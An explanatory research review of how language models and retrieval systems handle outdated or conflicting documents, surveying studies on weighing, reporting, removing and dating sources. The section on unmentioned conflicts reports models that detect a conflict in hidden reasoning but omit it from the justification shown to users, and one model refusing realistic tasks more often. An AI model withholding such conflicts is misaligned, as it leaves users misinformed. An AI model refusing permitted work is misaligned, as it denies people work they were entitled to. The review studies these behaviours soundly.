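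Even a model that was perfectly calibrated at training needs to lower its confidence as its knowledge ages. If its 0.8 was accurate at its cutoff two years ago, and facts of this kind have a 10% chance of changing each year, the probability that A was true then and has stayed true is 0.8 × 0.9², or about 0.65. The model should now trust a document with r = 0.7 over its own answer, although 0.7 would not have been enough against the original 0.8. A model that doesn't make this adjustment will reject some documents that are more likely to be right than its own answer.

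The problem may be worst for well-known facts. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage on each side, its memorization ratio reached 80% for the most popular subjects, perhaps because they appeared so often in its training data. A lot has also been written about rules that stood for decades, like the Chevron doctrine. A model trained before such a rule changed is likely to be very confident about it, and nothing in its training will have lowered that confidence.

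Supporters of weighing can answer that following the document also assumes a probability, since it treats r as always high enough to outweigh the other evidence. Lowering the model's confidence as its training data ages would at least make the assumption explicit, but it requires an estimate of how often each kind of fact changes. A shop can estimate this for refund periods from its own records, while a model reading an unfamiliar web page usually has to guess.

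## The case for reporting the disagreement

When a model can only guess which of two sources is right, it can show the user both answers and say that the sources disagree. If the sources give different return policies, for example, the user may know which one covers their purchase or be able to ask the shop. Even if they can't do either, they learn that the answer is uncertain, which they wouldn't learn from a plain "30 days".

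In 2022, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* argued that "systems should inform users of the multiple, conflicting answers". It suggested either a paragraph combining the answers or a list linking each one to its documents. Both require the system to detect the conflict first, so the researchers tested whether contradictions lowered a model's confidence. They gave it 100 passages per question and put a false answer into half of the passages that contained the correct one. The model's probability for the correct answer fell on only about 50% of the questions from real search queries and 70% of the trivia questions.

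A calibrator is a small separate model that decides whether the main model should answer or abstain. One trained on passages with swapped names made the right decision in 99% of new cases of the same kind. When the conflicting passages came from 2018 and 2021 copies of Wikipedia, it was right in only 29% of cases. Training on conflicts between the two copies raised this to 93%, although that test had only 55 questions. A system that has learned to spot artificial contradictions may therefore miss the ones that outdated pages cause.

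### Five kinds of disagreement

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) argues that the right response depends on why the sources disagree. It defines five categories, each with its own expected answer, and labels 458 questions by category.

| Category | Example question | Expected answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt | 161 |
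| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Summarize the different sides neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Give the current answer, with older ones optional | 62 |
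| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the inaccurate source | 5 |

The questions came from existing datasets that were likely to produce conflicts, so the proportions don't show how common each category is in ordinary searches. For each question, the researchers collected up to ten Google results and extracted the most relevant part of each page. Two annotators with linguistic training labeled each question independently and discussed any disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. The annotators could also see an answer that a Gemini model had generated from each page, but were told to treat it only as a hint. They recorded the correct answer when a question had only one.

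The annotators separated complementary information from conflicting opinions by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources. Nobody can agree that both 35 and 38 countries currently recognize same-sex marriage, but each figure may have been right when its author wrote it. Dating the figures resolves the disagreement. The model should give the current figure, because presenting the two as rival views suggests a controversy that doesn't exist and leaves the user to work out which is current. One answer that Cattan and colleagues approved gave the number of visitors to the International Space Station as 279 as of March 2024 and added that older sources gave lower figures.

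A newer article on fasting and diabetes does not replace an older one the way a new refund policy replaces the old policy. Its author may have read the same studies and weighed them differently, and an answer that gave only the newer view would hide that difference. For stale documents, the case for reporting the disagreement is strongest when the model can't tell which version is current, as with two undated refund pages.

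### How well models recognize the category

Cattan and colleagues gave five models the definitions, examples and search results, and asked them to name the category. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 65.3% correct, while GPT-4o scored 59.2%. Always choosing "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

Newer models have improved somewhat. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with the same prompt on 406 of the questions, and it scored 70.0%. It recognized 69% of the conflicts caused by outdated information, and 67% with the publication dates removed. When they reran Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 458 questions, it scored only 60.7%, perhaps because Google had changed the model or because the original paper left some settings unclear.

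Cattan and colleagues also tested whether having models predict the conflict category, or giving it to them, improved their answers. Another language model judged whether each answer followed the expected behavior, and it agreed with human raters on 89 of 100 test cases. With an ordinary prompt, between 59% and 68% of a model's answers did so. Having the model predict the category first and then use that prediction to write its answer raised the share by 9 points on average. Predicting the category and answering in a single step added 5.5 points according to the paper's text, but nearly 7 when calculated from its results table. Giving the models the annotators' category added 24 points, so much of the remaining difficulty was in recognizing the kind of conflict.

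The gains were very uneven. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, predicting the category first raised the share of suitable answers about conflicting opinions from 36% to 73%. For outdated information and misinformation combined, the share rose from 74% to 76%, a difference of about one question. Even with the correct category, the model gave an unsuitable answer to one in five of these questions. It often hedged or listed several possible answers when it should have given the current one. On matters of opinion, however, it tended to present only one side or to favor one.

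It is also unclear how much models still gain from predicting the category. Khatri and colleagues found a gain of 3.7 points with one judge model and no significant gain with another. The annotators' categories still helped under both judges. With the first judge, they raised the share of suitable answers about outdated information from 73% to 87%.

### Conflicts that models do not mention

Those tests concern documents that disagree with one another. A model can also report that a document conflicts with its trained-in knowledge, but often doesn't. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) selected multiple-choice questions that five recent models reliably answered correctly without documents, added a document that supported a wrong answer, and asked for a short justification with each choice. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini 3.5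 Flash and two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning, which chat interfaces often hide, than in the justification shown to the user.

The researchers also placed false documents in more realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet or updating a personal blog. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim more often than the other models, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse. The models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. They reported conflicts about as often in low-stakes tasks as in tasks whose results would reach the public with official authority.

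These documents were false from the start, but the effect probably extends to stale ones, which usually look plausible too. If so, models will tend to leave out the conflicts that users are least likely to notice themselves.

A related test suggests that models sometimes detect conflicts they don't report. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) told models to adopt two incompatible personas. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked whether both could be satisfied, but in only 22% when simply given a task. An operator might therefore get more reports by asking the model, in a separate step, whether the sources agree. That step could also raise false alarms, since the models Luo and colleagues tested occasionally reported a conflict when the document was correct.

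### When an agent has to act

A chatbot that finds two refund periods can list both and let the user choose, but an agent processing a return has to accept it, refuse it or wait. If the agent asked about every conflict, it would be nearly useless with a document store that keeps old versions, because almost every search could return both a current and an outdated version, as happened in Murshed's test.

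The agent has options between choosing a side and stopping. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 541 cases for *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* in which an agent's memories of a user disagree and the request doesn't give enough information to settle the matter. In one, the user asks which documents to gather for an insurance claim. A written policy and a spoken exception differ on how to file, and nobody has confirmed that the exception is valid. The agent can still advise the user to keep all the evidence and get the exception confirmed in writing. In other cases, it could give a conditional answer ("if you bought it after 1 July, you have 60 days") or try something that is easy to undo.

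Five models were better at recognizing these conflicts than at adjusting their recommendations or asking useful questions, even when they had all the relevant memories. An agent that notices a disagreement therefore still needs to choose a suitable action.

### Whether users check

Reporting also depends on users acting on what they see. Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested how people treat the sources attached to an answer in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025). In March 2024, they recruited 303 people online and had each person ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the website cut to three sentences.

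The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Those who saw citations got either relevant search results or links taken at random from other participants' questions. Hovering over a citation showed its web address.

Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, and five citations earned no more trust than one. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. This may overstate how often people checked, because the researchers counted hovering over a link as a check, whether or not the participant read the page.

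When participants checked random citations, the advantage disappeared. Their average rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants generally trusted answers less when they checked citations, though they may have checked because they already doubted the answer.

A chatbot that attaches both refund pages to the answer "30 days" could therefore gain users' trust without prompting them to compare the pages. The experiment did not test an answer such as "one page gives 30 days and another gives 60", which is much harder to miss than a numbered link. Participants also had little reason to check, since nothing depended on the answers. A customer about to lose a refund might look more carefully, but may have no way to tell which page is current.

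### The cost of a mistake and the cost of a question

A system can report a conflict and still settle it. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) describes a system that states both the document's claim and the model's own knowledge, then either commits to an answer or abstains. Before answering, the model writes notes from its own knowledge about the facts in the document. In tests that paired wrong documents with questions the model could answer unaided, a Qwen model answered correctly 8% of the time when it only read the document and 67% of the time when it also wrote notes. A smaller Llama model improved from 12% to 32%.

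The scoring rule for committing to an answer gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If q is the probability that the best available answer is right, answering earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average. The system should therefore answer only if q is above 0.5.

The same reasoning works with other costs. Suppose a wrong action costs L, a question to a person costs c, and the person always knows the answer. Acting without asking costs (1 − q)L on average, so the agent should do so only if this is less than c:

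q > 1 − c/L

If asking an employee costs a shop $4 and wrongly refusing a refund costs it $40, the agent should act alone only when q is above 0.9. If the agent is about to change the refund period on the whole website, and a mistake would cost $4,000, the threshold rises to 0.999. If a mistake would cost only $5, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the agent should choose the more likely of the two answers. An overconfident model will ask too rarely under this rule, and models seldom abstain even when offered the option.

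The person may also be wrong. If h is the probability that their answer is right, asking costs c + (1 − h)L, and the threshold becomes:

q > h − c/L

An employee who looks up the policy might be right 98% of the time, which puts the threshold for the $40 refund at 0.88. A customer who accepts whatever the agent suggests is right only as often as the agent, so h equals q and asking adds a cost without reducing mistakes. The shop would do better to send the question to whoever maintains the returns page, who can also correct the page so the agent doesn't have to ask again.

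## The case for removing expired documents before the model reads them

Supporters of removal treat staleness as a fault in the knowledge store. They argue that the best time to fix it is when a rule changes, because the person making the change knows which page it replaces and when it takes effect. Fixing it once covers every later question, whereas a model that weighs or reports the conflict between the old and new pages has to do so each time.

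Murshed measured how much expired statements reduce accuracy when they stay in the context. Two systems returned the same first result for all 468 test questions, and it was almost always the current fact. One system removed the older versions, while the other left them among the remaining results. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights answered 98% of the questions correctly with the older versions removed and 33% with them left in. GLM-4.6 scored 98% and 68%. The statements had no dates in these tests. When Murshed added the year to each one, the Qwen model scored 98% either way and GLM-4.6 scored 97% and 96%. Removal therefore helps most where the context lacks reliable dates.

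### Searching within one version

Software documentation suits this approach because its publishers number the versions. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) gives the example of a developer who asks how stable the function assert.CallTracker is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. A plain vector search returns passages from versions 14, 15 and 16. Only the version 16 passage marks the function as deprecated, meaning developers should stop using it.

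VersionRAG organizes the documents into a graph, a set of records joined by links, before anyone asks a question. The graph has five levels: categories, documents, versions, passages and changes. A language model reads the first pages of each file to find its title and version number. A program then groups the versions of each document and links them in order. VersionRAG stores the version number with each passage's vector. It records changes from the publisher's list if there is one. Otherwise it compares neighboring versions line by line, and a language model describes the differences.

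A language model sorts each question into one of three kinds. For a question about the content of a particular version, the program searches only that version's passages, so the version 16 passage can't reach the context. For a question about which versions exist, the program reads them from the graph. For a question about when something changed, such as "In which version was assert.deepEqual() removed?", the program searches the change records. A plain search can't answer that question because the later pages no longer mention the function.

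Huwiler and colleagues tested the system on 100 questions about 34 files of documentation and release notes. They compared it with plain vector search and with GraphRAG, which builds a general graph of the things a text mentions. These are the results with DeepSeek-R1 70B:

| Type of question | Number | Plain search | GraphRAG | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 60 | 77% | 70% | 93% |
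| Which versions exist | 20 | 35% | 80% | 100% |
| What changed | 20 | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| All | 100 | 58% | 64% | 90% |

VersionRAG correctly answered all 20 content questions that depended on a particular version, while plain search correctly answered 55% of them. The gain was much smaller with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, which scored 55% with VersionRAG and 47% with plain search. Llama misclassified the type of question 24% of the time, compared with 8% for DeepSeek. Mistakes made while building the graph also persist. Accuracy was 74% when Llama built the graph and DeepSeek answered the questions.

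The same researchers designed the test and the system, and the test suits the system. A developer may well name a version in a question, but a customer who asks "How long do I have to return this?" won't. The system also needs a version number in a file's first pages, and it can't match versions to calendar dates, so it couldn't identify which features appeared in the third quarter of 2023 or which refund policy applied last October.

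### A ledger with two kinds of date

A two-time ledger can answer questions about dates because it records both when a fact held and when the system learned it. It stores facts as a subject, a relation and a value, such as "standard refund period", "is" and "30 days". Suppose that rule began on 1 January 2024. On 1 June 2026, the shop announces that the period will be 60 days from 1 July. The ledger then contains two rows:

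| Value | Holds from | Holds until | Start recorded | End recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 January 2024 | 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2024 | 1 June 2026 |
| 60 days | 1 July 2026 | Not known | 1 June 2026 | – |

A supersession rule keeps the ledger up to date. When a new statement has the same subject and relation as a current row but a different value, the program gives the old row an end date and adds a new row. If the value is the same, the statement is a duplicate. If no row has that subject and relation, the program adds the statement as a new fact. The program doesn't need to measure similarity or use a language model to decide which value is current.

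To answer a question about a date t, the program keeps only the rows for which

holds from ≤ t ≤ holds until

On 15 June 2026, a question about the current returns policy gets the answer "30 days". On 7 October 2026, the same question gets "60 days". If a customer asks on that later date how long the shop allowed for returns last October, t falls in October 2025 and the answer is "30 days". A document store that had deleted the 30-day page could not answer the question about last October.

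The recording dates show what information was available to the system when it gave an answer. Suppose an agent told a customer on 20 May 2026 that purchases in August would have a 30-day limit, and this turned out to be wrong. The ledger shows that the system had no information about the change until 1 June, so retrieval was not at fault.

Xu proposed a looser design called SmartVector, which attaches a validity period to each passage but uses it to adjust the passage's ranking instead of removing it. The ranking score is weighted 35% on similarity, 25% on time, 25% on confidence and 15% on links with other passages. Starting confidence depends on the type of source, such as 0.95 for an official database, 0.75 for a wiki and 0.30 for a chat message.

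Xu's test on synthetic policies included 60 questions about past dates. Similarity alone found the right version for one of the 60, while SmartVector found it for 70%. A simpler score using only similarity and time found it for 72%. Across all 138 questions, the simpler score also did better than SmartVector, at 67% against 62%. Xu suspects that SmartVector's confidence score gave an advantage to older versions from authoritative sources.

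The published time score can also be lower for a rule that is still in force than for one that has expired. A passage outside its validity period gets 0.05, while the score of a passage inside it starts at 1 and halves every 30 days, falling below 0.05 after about 130 days. Excluding passages outside their validity period, as the ledger does, avoids this problem.

### Tests of the supersession rule

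Yadav tested a supersession rule in MemStrata, a memory product he or she sells. The four test sets covered renamed functions, changed settings, software upgrades and API changes. Each had 20 to 30 pairs of statements that differed in only one value, such as a session timeout of 1,800 or 3,600 seconds. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered 95–100% of the questions correctly with MemStrata and 20–47% with ordinary retrieval.

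Much of that gap came from the model declining to answer when it saw both values. When Yadav made it answer, ordinary retrieval gave the right value for 60–85% of the questions and an outdated one for 15–40%. MemStrata gave the right value for 93–100% and an outdated one for at most 3%. The supersession rule seems to explain the improvement. In tests where the model could again decline, average accuracy fell from 99% to 33% when Yadav turned off only that rule.

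However, the test sentences were unusually easy to match. A language model first has to extract the subject, relation and value from each statement, and it did this correctly for 97% of the renamed-function pairs. One example in its instructions was identical to a test sentence. On a fifth set, which put the changed facts into free prose, extraction worked for only about 44% of the pairs, and MemStrata scored 62%, compared with 74% for ordinary retrieval with a re-ranker. Yadav left this set out of the main results on the grounds that it measured extraction, not the supersession rule. But a working system needs both, and most wikis and policy pages are written in free prose.

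Murshed tested Graphiti, another memory system that records validity periods, but not MemStrata itself. On a sample of 150 changing facts, Graphiti marked 157 of 179 superseded statements as invalid. Its default search did not use those marks, and it put the current fact first for only 35% of the questions, compared with 46% for plain vector search. When Murshed moved the valid statements to the top, the current fact came first for 83% of the questions, and the share of correct answers rose from 59% to 89%.

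*Ground Truth First* (2026) reports a similar problem with a two-time ledger. A model using the ledger answered 72 of 81 questions correctly, compared with 79 when the history was in ordinary prose. The paper attributes the lower score to the ledger's output, which put superseded values back in front of the model. Recording that a fact has expired does little good if the search still returns it.

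### When the rule misses a change or retires the wrong fact

A supersession rule works only if the program recognizes that two statements concern the same fact. The same policy might be called a "refund period" on one page and a "returns window" on another. Murshed tested several ways of matching statements about people and organizations, first with full names throughout and then with short forms in every later statement. A rule that looked for the exact name put the current value first for 97% of the questions with full names and 17% with short forms. Matching by vector similarity fell from 86% to 51%.

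When names appeared in short forms, allowing partial matches between names raised the result to 71%, and applying the same matching to the question raised it to 83%. Adding a complete list of short forms raised it to 91%. A language model asked to match the statements reached only 46%, mostly because it treated new versions of a fact as separate facts. Good matching may therefore depend on someone maintaining a list of names, which adds work for the same people who had not retired the old page.

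The opposite error occurs when a new statement limits an old one without replacing it. Suppose the shop announces that customers have 14 days to return sale items. If the program records the subject as "refund period", it will retire the 60-day rule for everything else. If it records "refund period for sale items", it will correctly keep both rules. The rule for retiring old statements can't correct a wrong subject, because the program chooses the subject when it reads the sentence.

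*MEMOIR* (2026) proposes having language models judge whether a new statement replaces an old one or is independent of it, and retiring the old one only if more than 60% of the verdicts favor replacement. It has not yet tested this at a realistic scale. Such judgments can go wrong, as Murshed found with ERASE, a method in which a language model edits related facts whenever a new one arrives. With GLM-4.6, 98% of answers were correct, but with the smaller Qwen model, 13% of the facts had no surviving version in the search results because the model had deleted facts that the new statement didn't mention.

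Many documents also lack a reliable date. A program can go by the order in which statements arrive instead, but this fails when someone imports an old wiki after the new policy is already in the store. The program then retires the 60-day rule in favor of the old page, so the model has no conflict to weigh or report. When Murshed simulated this by delivering the outdated version last for a quarter of the facts, the exact-name rule's score fell from 97% to 73%. A rule that checked timestamps before retiring anything stayed at 97%, but it fell to 49% when Murshed shuffled the timestamps.

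Supersession also makes a mistaken new message more harmful. If a colleague writes in a chat that the refund window is now 90 days, a simple supersession rule retires the correct 60-day policy, while a ranking rule at least leaves it in the document store. The shop could allow only official policy pages to retire other policy pages, and send any other contradiction to an employee. Scoring sources by type is a weaker protection. In Xu's test, the full SmartVector system did no better than similarity alone on questions that involved mistaken chat messages.

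Keeping retired statements means such mistakes can be undone. In Murshed's tests, marking statements as invalid worked as well as deleting them when the matching was accurate, though the store was about twice as large.

### A curated collection against the open web

An operator can't remove outdated pages from other people's websites, but can restrict an agent to a collection that editors have checked. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. Iceland was preparing for a referendum in August 2026 on whether to resume membership talks.

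The researchers generated 287 questions from the public debate. Google's Gemini models answered each one twice, once from the service's archive and once by searching the web. The archive contained about 670 relevant articles, written by experts between 2011 and 2013 and never updated. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

Reviewers judged that 91.5% of the web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of the archive answers. They reviewed both answers to 179 questions, of which 82 got a suitable answer only from the web and 8 only from the archive. When the archive lacked the necessary material, the model's output usually indicated this instead of giving a guess. That is reasonable for a public service, but the citizen still has no answer.

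Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers and 6% of the archive answers, but they could mark archive articles only as outdated and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The study supports the claim that the open web brings in weak sources, but it can't show which method relied more on stale ones.

Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of those from the archive publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web. Factual accuracy did not differ statistically significantly (89% against 85%). The two groups of answers covered different sets of questions, since the archive could answer only some of the questions. The results suggest that the archive's main weakness was coverage, which editors could improve by adding new articles and revising old ones.

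A service that wants both the web's coverage and the archive's trustworthiness can tell the model which websites to prefer, but this has a limited effect. Einarsson and colleagues ran the web searches with and without a list of trusted sites in the instructions. The list raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%, so about four in five citations still went elsewhere. An operator who wants an agent to use only checked sources has to restrict what the search can return.

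## Can models tell from dates that a document no longer applies?

If an expired page hasn't been removed, the model may still see its publication date, and the prompt can give today's date. The model can use the two dates to work out how old the page is, but not when the rule on it stopped applying. It has to know that end date from training, find it in another document or read it on the page itself.

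### How often an outdated document overturns a correct answer

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals, cases in which an official source supported one answer and a later source supported another. Of these, 87 come from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from platform policy. For each reversal, they wrote a question and two documents, one for the old answer and one for the current answer. Each document contains little more than a year and a recommended action.

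They calculated a poisoning rate:

P = W / E

Here E is the number of questions the model answers correctly without any document, and W is how many of those it no longer answers correctly after reading the outdated one. The 30% given earlier for Llama 3.1 8B, for example, means that it lost 16 of 53 correct answers.

That figure comes from a test of four prompts. The researchers introduced the outdated document either with a neutral header ("Retrieved documentation from", followed by the year) or with one that called it the "most current" documentation. They also either gave no instruction or told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. These are the medical results:

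| Prompt | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral header | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" header | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral header, told to follow | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" header, told to follow | 76% | 66% |

With the neutral header, when the models were also instructed to follow the document, each got another 19 answers wrong that it had previously got right, and none of its wrong answers became right. The false "most current" label made a clear difference only for Qwen, and only without the instruction.

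The comparison across the four fields used the harshest prompt, which included both the false label and the instruction. GPT-5.5 probably received it too, since the researchers used the same wording in all their behavioral tests.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
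| Llama 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

The four open models' rates range from 17% to 91%, and the larger models did worse in medicine but better in software. GPT-5.5 did worst in medicine, where it lost 74 of 83 answers. It lost 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, although such small samples leave a wide margin of error.

These rates partly reflect models following the prompt. A model that reads "most current" above a document has some reason to ignore the year beside it, and an operator who adds the instruction is asking it to. The highest rates probably depend on a misleading prompt, but the problem also occurs without one. With the neutral header and no instruction, the two small models still lost between 15% and 44% of their correct answers outside medicine.

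### Changing only the date of the question

A model could get a low poisoning rate by ignoring every document, which would also make retrieval useless. To test whether models distinguish valid documents from expired ones, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old advice ended. They gave each model the same old document twice. In one prompt the evaluation date, the date on which the question is supposed to arise, fell before the advice ended, and in the other it fell afterwards. Nothing else changed. The model chose between the old and the current answer, and the researchers calculated an applicability gap:

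G = R(valid) − R(expired)

R is the share of questions for which the model gives the document's old answer. If it does so for 45 of the 50 questions while the document is valid and for 38 after it has expired, the gap in R is 0.90 − 0.76 = 0.14. The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the document while it is valid and never after it has expired. It is 0 for a model that always follows the document or never does.

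The researchers tried three versions of the prompt. One gave only the dates, another added a sentence stating when the advice stopped applying, and the third put that information in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

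With dates alone, the models gave nearly the same answers before and after the advice ended. When the prompt stated the end date, the two large models switched answers almost every time. The small models improved much less, so they had trouble even when they only had to compare two dates.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models can apply a clear expiry rule but don't reliably infer one from ordinary dates. This may be partly because the dates didn't show whether a rule still applied. A document written before a rule changed, like the old refund page, can't show when the rule ended, so a model can switch to the new rule correctly only if it already knows when the change happened.

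Models seldom seem able to tell from dates that advice no longer applies, even when it is published medical advice. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) took guidelines that had changed once and asked models, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether the latest guideline at that time supported the old advice and whether it supported the new. GPT-5's answers switched in the right year for about 4% of the guidelines, and GPT-4.1's for about 2%. For 22% of the guidelines, GPT-4.1 endorsed the new advice for every year, including years before it existed. Most of GPT-5's answers (78%) followed no recognizable pattern.

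However, the scoring required a model to endorse the old advice in every year before the change, apparently including years before the older guideline came out, when "no" would have been reasonable. GPT-5's score may therefore understate its knowledge of the history. Even so, the result is consistent with the small gaps in the test with dates alone.

### Swapping the model's internal states

Ahmed and colleagues also looked at how the large models used the evaluation date. For each model, they chose 20 reversals where it preferred the old answer at the earlier date and the current answer at the later one. They ran the prompt with the earlier date and copied the hidden state at the date's position. Then they ran the prompt with the later date and pasted the copied state into the same position. If the date determines the answer, this swap should move the model back towards the old answer.

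The swap moved the difference between the two answers' scores by 23.1 logits in Qwen 72B and 7.8 in Llama 70B, about as much as changing the date itself. Swapping states at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, moved the difference by less than 0.1. But the researchers made the swap at the start of the network, where the state at a position holds little more than the text there. Replacing that state is almost the same as retyping the date, so the similar effect mainly confirms that the method works.

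In Llama, 75% of the effect had reached the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, by layer 39. In Qwen, 80% had reached it by layer 63. Attention heads, the components that move information between positions, contributed most when the effect first appeared. The same heads helped the models compare two dates without any document and judge whether a number passed a threshold. In layer 39 of Llama, the selected heads accounted for 39% of the effect in the expiry task, 36% in the date comparison and 35% in the number task. The models seem to use a general ability to compare things rather than a special mechanism for recognizing expired documents.

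These results show that the evaluation date can cause a model to change its answer. They don't show how often it does, because the researchers selected reversals on which the models had already switched correctly. The models also chose between two fixed answers, so the same heads may matter less when a model writes freely or works as an agent.

The work on hidden states also did not produce a way to prevent poisoning. In a separate experiment, the researchers pushed a Qwen model's hidden states in a direction associated with current answers. This corrected at most 2 of 14 wrong medical answers and 1 of 14 wrong legal ones, which was not clearly better than random pushes of the same size.

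### When the current page is there too

If the context contains both versions, the model no longer needs to know when the old rule ended and can usually answer a question about the present by seeing which page is newer. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HoH* with facts that changed in Wikipedia between June and November 2024. Their collection contains 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and at least one outdated one, and they used 10,000 for their main tests. Every passage included the date its page was last modified. The prompt gave the current date, asked for an up-to-date answer and told the model to reply "Unsure" if it didn't know.

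The table gives the share of correct answers. The first two columns of results compare contexts with three passages each. A distracting passage resembles the question but doesn't answer it. In the last two columns, the context contained only the current and the outdated passage. GPT-4o answered a sample of 1,000 questions.

| Model | Current, two distracting | Current, outdated, one distracting | Current first, then outdated | Outdated first, then current |
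|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 93% | 81% | 90% | 75% |
| Llama 8B | 89% | 67% | 71% | 64% |
| Qwen 7B | 77% | 54% | 42% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 78% | 75% | 81% |

Replacing one distracting passage with an outdated one lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 points. Wrong answers rose from 4–5% to 14–20%, and the rest of the loss came from models replying that they were unsure. The Llama models did better with the current passage first, and Qwen and GPT-4o did better with it last. This order effect is even stronger evidence that the models weren't simply comparing dates, since that would have worked equally well in either order.

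This result seems to conflict with Murshed's test, where adding a year to each statement raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 33% to 98%. Murshed used single sentences, each with its own year, and a model twice as large as the Qwen model in Ouyang and colleagues' test. Ouyang and colleagues used longer passages, often dated only a month apart. Each date was the modification date of the whole page, which doesn't show which sentences changed. Models may therefore use dates well when they are very easy to compare, but badly when the text looks more like an ordinary search result.

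When the context contained only the outdated passage and a distracting one, Llama 70B gave a wrong answer 83% of the time. Without any documents, it was wrong 29% of the time and usually replied that it was unsure. The outdated pages were at most a few months old, so their dates were weak evidence that they no longer applied.

Noticing that something is outdated doesn't always stop a model from using it. Ouyang and colleagues gave models both passages and had them judge whether each answer, current and outdated, was up to date. On questions where Llama 70B judged both correctly, it had answered 93% correctly. Where it rejected the outdated answer but failed to recognize the current one, it had given a wrong answer 36% of the time. In a test by Ahmed and colleagues, Llama 8B labeled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones,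 so the label wasn't very informative. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it failed on 35 of the 53 questions it could answer unaided.

### Invented publication dates

Models respond to dates when they rank documents. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to sort 100 passages by relevance for each of 129 search queries. They then added an invented publication date to every passage, starting with 1 January 1926 for the top passage and moving one year later with each rank, to 1 January 2025 for the last. The models sorted the passages again with the text otherwise unchanged.

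All seven models moved passages with newer dates higher in their rankings. The average date of the top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the query set, and one passage moved 95 places. Rankings changed least with GPT-4o and the larger Qwen model, and most with Llama 3 8B.

Those shifts are small compared with what the design allowed. The top ten began with an average year of about 1930, and completely reversing the list would have made that average 90 years newer. The dates may not have caused all of the movement. The top ten began with the oldest possible set of dates, so any change in its membership would make it newer, and sorting a list again usually changes the order somewhat. A further run with the dates in the opposite order would have separated the effect of the dates from the effect of sorting again.

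Fang and colleagues ran a simpler test with pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. After a model chose one passage, they dated it to 1980 and the other to 2025, then asked again. Llama 3 8B reversed its choice for 25% of the pairs on average and Llama 3 70B for 21%, compared with 12% and 9% for the two Qwen models. Breaking a tie by date is often sensible, but these models also did it when neither passage was relevant to the query.

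All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently. The results don't contradict the small applicability gaps. In the ranking test, the model was given many dates and could rank passages with later dates higher without checking whether the older ones were still true. The test with one old document had no newer label to favor. A model can therefore favor newer labels and still be unable to tell whether an older text applies.

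### When the older text is the right one

The newest document doesn't always govern the case. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on German laws that had changed. In one question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge is available to decide. The current law allows this, but that rule took effect in August 2017, so the order was unlawful. A model that applies the newest text gets the case wrong.

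The researchers asked 113 such questions about a single legal provision. GPT-5.2 reached the right outcome for 50% of them without tools and 47% with its own web search, while Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 35% to 64%. Many questions had only two possible outcomes, so a model could often be right by luck. The scores for applying the right version of the law are more revealing. GPT-5.2 with web search fully met that standard in only 45% of its answers, compared with 63% for Claude.

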